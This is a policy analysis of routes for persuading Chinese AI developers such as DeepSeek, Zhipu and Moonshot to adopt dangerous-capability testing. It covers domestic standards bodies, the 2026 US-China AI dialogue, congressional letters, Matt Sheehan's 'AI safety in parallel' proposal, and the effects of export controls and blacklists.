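The best way to persuade Chinese AI companies to handle dangerous models more carefully depends on why they make safety statements. If they follow Beijing, a meeting with a standards committee will achieve more than a letter to DeepSeek. If they respond to foreign expectations, the letter may be the better choice. A third possibility, illustrated by the history of DeepSeek's red lines, is that companies take up foreign ideas only after a Chinese institution has published its own version.

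| | If domestic signals lead | If international exposure leads | If foreign ideas need domestic adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to approach | Ministries, TC260, CAICT, scientific advisers | Companies, their investors and paying customers | Chinese institutes that write frameworks and tests |
| What to ask for | Tests for dangerous capabilities in standards or model filing | A published framework, outside testing, answers to surveys | A Chinese version of a foreign method |
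| Sign of success | Many companies report the same new test soon after an official text | Companies with foreign ties act first, without an official text | A company uses the Chinese version and keeps its limits |
| Likely failure | Officials agree on words that never reach companies | Companies sign and then do nothing | The Chinese body drops the demanding parts |

### If companies follow Beijing

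The aim here is to get tests for severe risks into documents that companies already have to read. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation recorded in May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that asking companies directly may not work because Chinese laboratories have so many compliance obligations that they add little voluntary testing. American laboratories historically had few obligations and put more energy into voluntary tests. If Sheehan is right, staff at a Chinese company would have to fit a foreigner's request around the work they must do anyway. A test that the CAC adds to model filing would become part of that work.

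It is hard to find an official who can order such a test. The Foreign Ministry represents China in AI talks, but Asia Society notes that the ministry lacks the technical capacity and rank to direct bodies such as the CAC and MIIT. The Commerce Ministry has power over exports, though higher bodies can step in. Shanghai AI Laboratory knows how to test advanced models, but Asia Society found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release.

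A foreign official needs at least two Chinese counterparts, one who understands the tests and one who can require them. TC260's working group on AI safety and the CAC would be a plausible pair, since the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group and the CAC runs model filing. TC260 has published its framework every September, so anyone hoping to influence the 2027 version would probably need to reach the drafters by that spring.

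A good smaller request would be for CAICT to name the companies behind the Chinese models it already tests, which it usually doesn't do. A company with poor results would then have to explain them within China, even if no foreigner asked.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The biggest attempt at this route is the official dialogue that the Biden administration started with the Chinese government. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was at first unreceptive, partly because it resented export controls, but later decided that talking had little downside. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed after the change of American president. Asia Society says this happened because generalist diplomats and security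 officials ran it, with no institution behind them that could both test models and act on the results.

Gewirtz said the Trump administration at first mocked AI safety but took it more seriously after Anthropic described what its Mythos model could do. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. Trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before the second meeting.

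| 2026 | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to set up a government dialogue |
| September | Trade negotiators in the United States | First conversation about AI |
| 24 September | Trump and Xi in Washington | A formal dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Agreement that humans must be involved in major military decisions |

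The September agreement left unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, it still had not been made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the governments also used different names: the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

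The part of the dialogue most relevant to companies was testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade talks that led to the dialogue, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later mention no such exchange (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent praised was about military operations, so it called for no action by Moonshot or Alibaba.

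If companies need permission to discuss severe risks, the dialogue has probably helped a little, because Xi has now raised the subject with an American president. But the dialogue has produced no known test or standard that a company could adopt. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreement there that named a technical institution on each side and required them to compare tests would matter more to companies than another statement about human control.

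### If companies respond to foreign expectations

Before the Seoul summit, the organisers invited several Chinese companies to sign its safety commitments, but only Zhipu did, and it then published no safety framework. The reviewers at *Nature* had more success with DeepSeek because they could ask for changes before its paper was published. A summit host could similarly require companies to publish a framework before giving them speaking places.

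Foreign customers have less influence than the popularity of Chinese models suggests. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one. They can download the weights for free, so they have no payments to withhold. Customers who pay to use a model on the developer's servers are better placed to ask questions. Asia Society found that foreign demand for running models had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories.

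Investors can most easily question Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares trade in Hong Kong. They could ask which test result would stop a release and who has the authority to stop it. DeepSeek is harder for investors to question. Asia Society describes it as partly state-owned and valued on the expectation of state support.

Public ratings are cheap and need no permission, but they should give companies a reason to cooperate. Separate grades for disclosure and safety practice would at least let a company like Zhipu see what it gained by answering a survey.

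Foreign governments can also engage Chinese companies by testing their open models, whether or not the developers agree. A government tester could show the company its results before publishing them, offer to explain the method and ask what the company found in its own tests. The approach would succeed if the company included the same test in its next model report before any Chinese body had asked for it.

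### What Ro Khanna asked

Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, publicly appealed on 17 September for Chinese laboratories to help pace frontier AI, and got no known answer. By the end of the month he had also written to the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He asked about AI that improves itself, the companies' plans for human-level AI and superintelligence, ways to shut a model down in an emergency, how they test their models, and international checks on what they do.

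The questions were reasonable, but Chinese executives would have found most of them risky to answer. A company can't commit China to international verification. Other American politicians could quote a frank answer about superintelligence as proof that China was racing, and officials in Beijing might ask why the company was discussing national policy with the US Congress.

Nothing public connects the letters to the safety measures that Moonshot and DeepSeek announced later in the year.

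The domestic-signal explanation predicts that such an appeal will achieve little. But the appeal is a poor test of foreign influence in general, because Khanna could offer the companies nothing in return. A better approach would be to ask one question that a safety team can answer by itself, such as whether it tests a model without its filters before releasing the weights. Going through an organisation the company already works with would also help. DeepSeek, for example, has paid Concordia AI to test a model.

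By December, Khanna was focusing on American law. That month, he told an unofficial hearing that Congress should regulate and tax AI to protect jobs, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

### If foreign ideas need a Chinese publisher

On this view, foreigners should supply methods that Chinese bodies can issue and take credit for as their own. There are two partial precedents. CAICT's pledge appeared seven months after Seoul and reused much of the Seoul text. Red lines took longer, and DeepSeek's policy came almost three years after the scientists' meeting in Beijing. A funder probably won't see results within a year.

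A shared vocabulary for incidents would be a good place to start. At the Shanghai conference in July, Asia Society heard a proposal for countries to keep their own rules but agree on types of incident, a reporting format and thresholds for urgent reports. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 while they were adversaries. TC260 could put such a list into a Chinese standard without endorsing American policy, and the list would fill the biggest gap in the September agreement. Several people at the conference also suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

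Experts disagree about which risks to raise first. Alvin Wang Graylin, an Asia Society contributor, concluded after the conference that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China, and that cooperation to stop people from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Sheehan suggested on ChinaTalk that China worries less than the United States about foreign terrorists using AI to make weapons, but Gewirtz disagreed. Both conversations took place before TC260's Framework 3.0, which covers loss of control in detail, so the subject is probably easier to raise now.

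Hacking is the easiest topic to raise with companies, because Zhipu and Moonshot have already restricted models over it. It is more sensitive between governments, since Washington accuses China of cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Asia Society thinks official talks might do better to begin with biological and nuclear risks, because neither country wants others to acquire biological or nuclear weapons.

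The main danger is that a Chinese body will keep the easy parts of a method and drop the rest. CAICT, for example, left out Seoul's thresholds and the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous. A funder should therefore check that a commitment still includes the rule against deployment before counting how many companies have signed it. Laboratories could make that rule harder to remove by writing it into the test procedure, for example as an instruction to halt the release and retest if a model reaches a certain score.

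### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a modest plan for the official dialogue. He expects each country to reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. The talks would aim to make AI safer in both countries and show each government what the other is doing. Officials would handle sensitive subjects, and experts outside government would discuss the rest.

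He thinks the most valuable exchange would be about how to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, though not from its censorship.

According to Sheehan, a long discussion between American and Chinese officials often makes it obvious whether each side has thought hard about a risk. He calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. He doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other, and the Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a risk.

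Sheehan firmly opposes loosening US export controls on chips in exchange for China doing more on AI safety, a deal China might offer. He argues that AI safety keeps changing and needs sustained effort, which a government won't make if it sees the work as a concession. If Chinese officials want only that bargain, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

This advice is hard to follow because the first conversation on AI took place within the trade consultations, as China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September (*商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry two weeks later when the dialogue would meet, its spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Holding the technical talks separately from the trade talks would make a bargain over chips less tempting.

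Sheehan doesn't explain how methods that officials exchange would reach DeepSeek or Moonshot. CAICT and TC260 could pass them on if the domestic-signal explanation is right. If it is wrong, officials could succeed in exchanging methods and still change little inside the companies.

### Objections to engagement

One objection to engagement is that talks produce only words. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Asia Society's account of the Shanghai conference gives the stronger objection that Beijing gives up little by making its offers, and that cooperation might make its content controls look respectable. Graylin replies that the sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences. He would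 accept an arrangement that improves on the present situation and creates a new way to check what the other side is doing.

That is a sensible standard for dealing with companies too. Most of the pledges so far don't meet it, because outsiders can't check whether the signatories kept them. A test that both countries recognise would meet it better, if someone publishes the results.

**Sharing tests could make Chinese models more dangerous.** Sheehan accepts that learning to test for an ability can help a developer build that ability. He favors sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. These figures are illustrative, and neither safety nor capability has an agreed scale.

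The risk is probably greatest for hacking, because test tasks with automatic scoring can also be used as training material. Sharing safeguards, descriptions of threats and general testing methods is safer than sharing unpublished tasks. Sharing tests that Zhipu already uses, such as ExploitBench, reveals much less.

**Foreign backing can discredit safety work inside China.** When American lawmakers asked DoorDash about its use of Chinese models, experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the request politically driven. Yicai reported that in November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups. An engineer at a Chinese company who proposes an American-funded test may have to defend the sponsor before anyone considers the test.

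Sheehan says China's AI policy community has no trouble learning from American ideas, and CAICT's use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies supports this. Problems seem to start when advice comes with pressure, as in Amodei's essay. Funders should still be open about their role, because a hidden sponsor would look much worse than an open one if someone discovered it.

### How chip controls and blacklists affect each route

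Export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance among the people Graylin met in July. Their most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its blacklists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for this, but Huawei wasn't, because it regards its listing as permanent. A promise of removal might therefore interest Alibaba but would mean little to Huawei.

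Graylin suggests removing a few non-sensitive companies from a US list as a conditional pilot, which Washington could reverse. Depending on the condition, this could become the kind of bargain Sheehan warns against. A company that runs safety tests only to get off the list may stop once it is removed.

Chip controls make government talks harder but not impossible. The leaders still met in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. These limits could hurt Chinese laboratories, which still train their best models largely on foreign chips that they use through partners abroad. Easing limits on sales of less advanced chips would be a weaker offer. Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy with a licence.

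Blacklists also make it harder to engage some of the organizations most worth talking to. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety association, is on the Entity List, which Asia Society says would make its participation in official talks awkward. Zhipu, the Chinese company most willing to answer foreign questions, is also on the list. In November 2026 two House committees published a report on Chinese models with an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). An American laboratory that worked with Zhipu on safety would have to justify this in Washington, so a British or Singaporean institute might be a better partner. Some members of Congress do support contact, though. House Democrats urged AI diplomacy with China before the September summit, in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI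 Diplomacy with China* (2026).

Published methods avoid most of these problems, because a Chinese institute can download and adapt them without a contract or a meeting. They are also the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which explanation is right. CAICT could add a public test to its existing tests, a company could run it unprompted, and Concordia AI could translate it. Government officials have less need to choose between the explanations. Only they can arrange a channel for serious incidents, and it would be worth having even if it never changed any company's safety statements.
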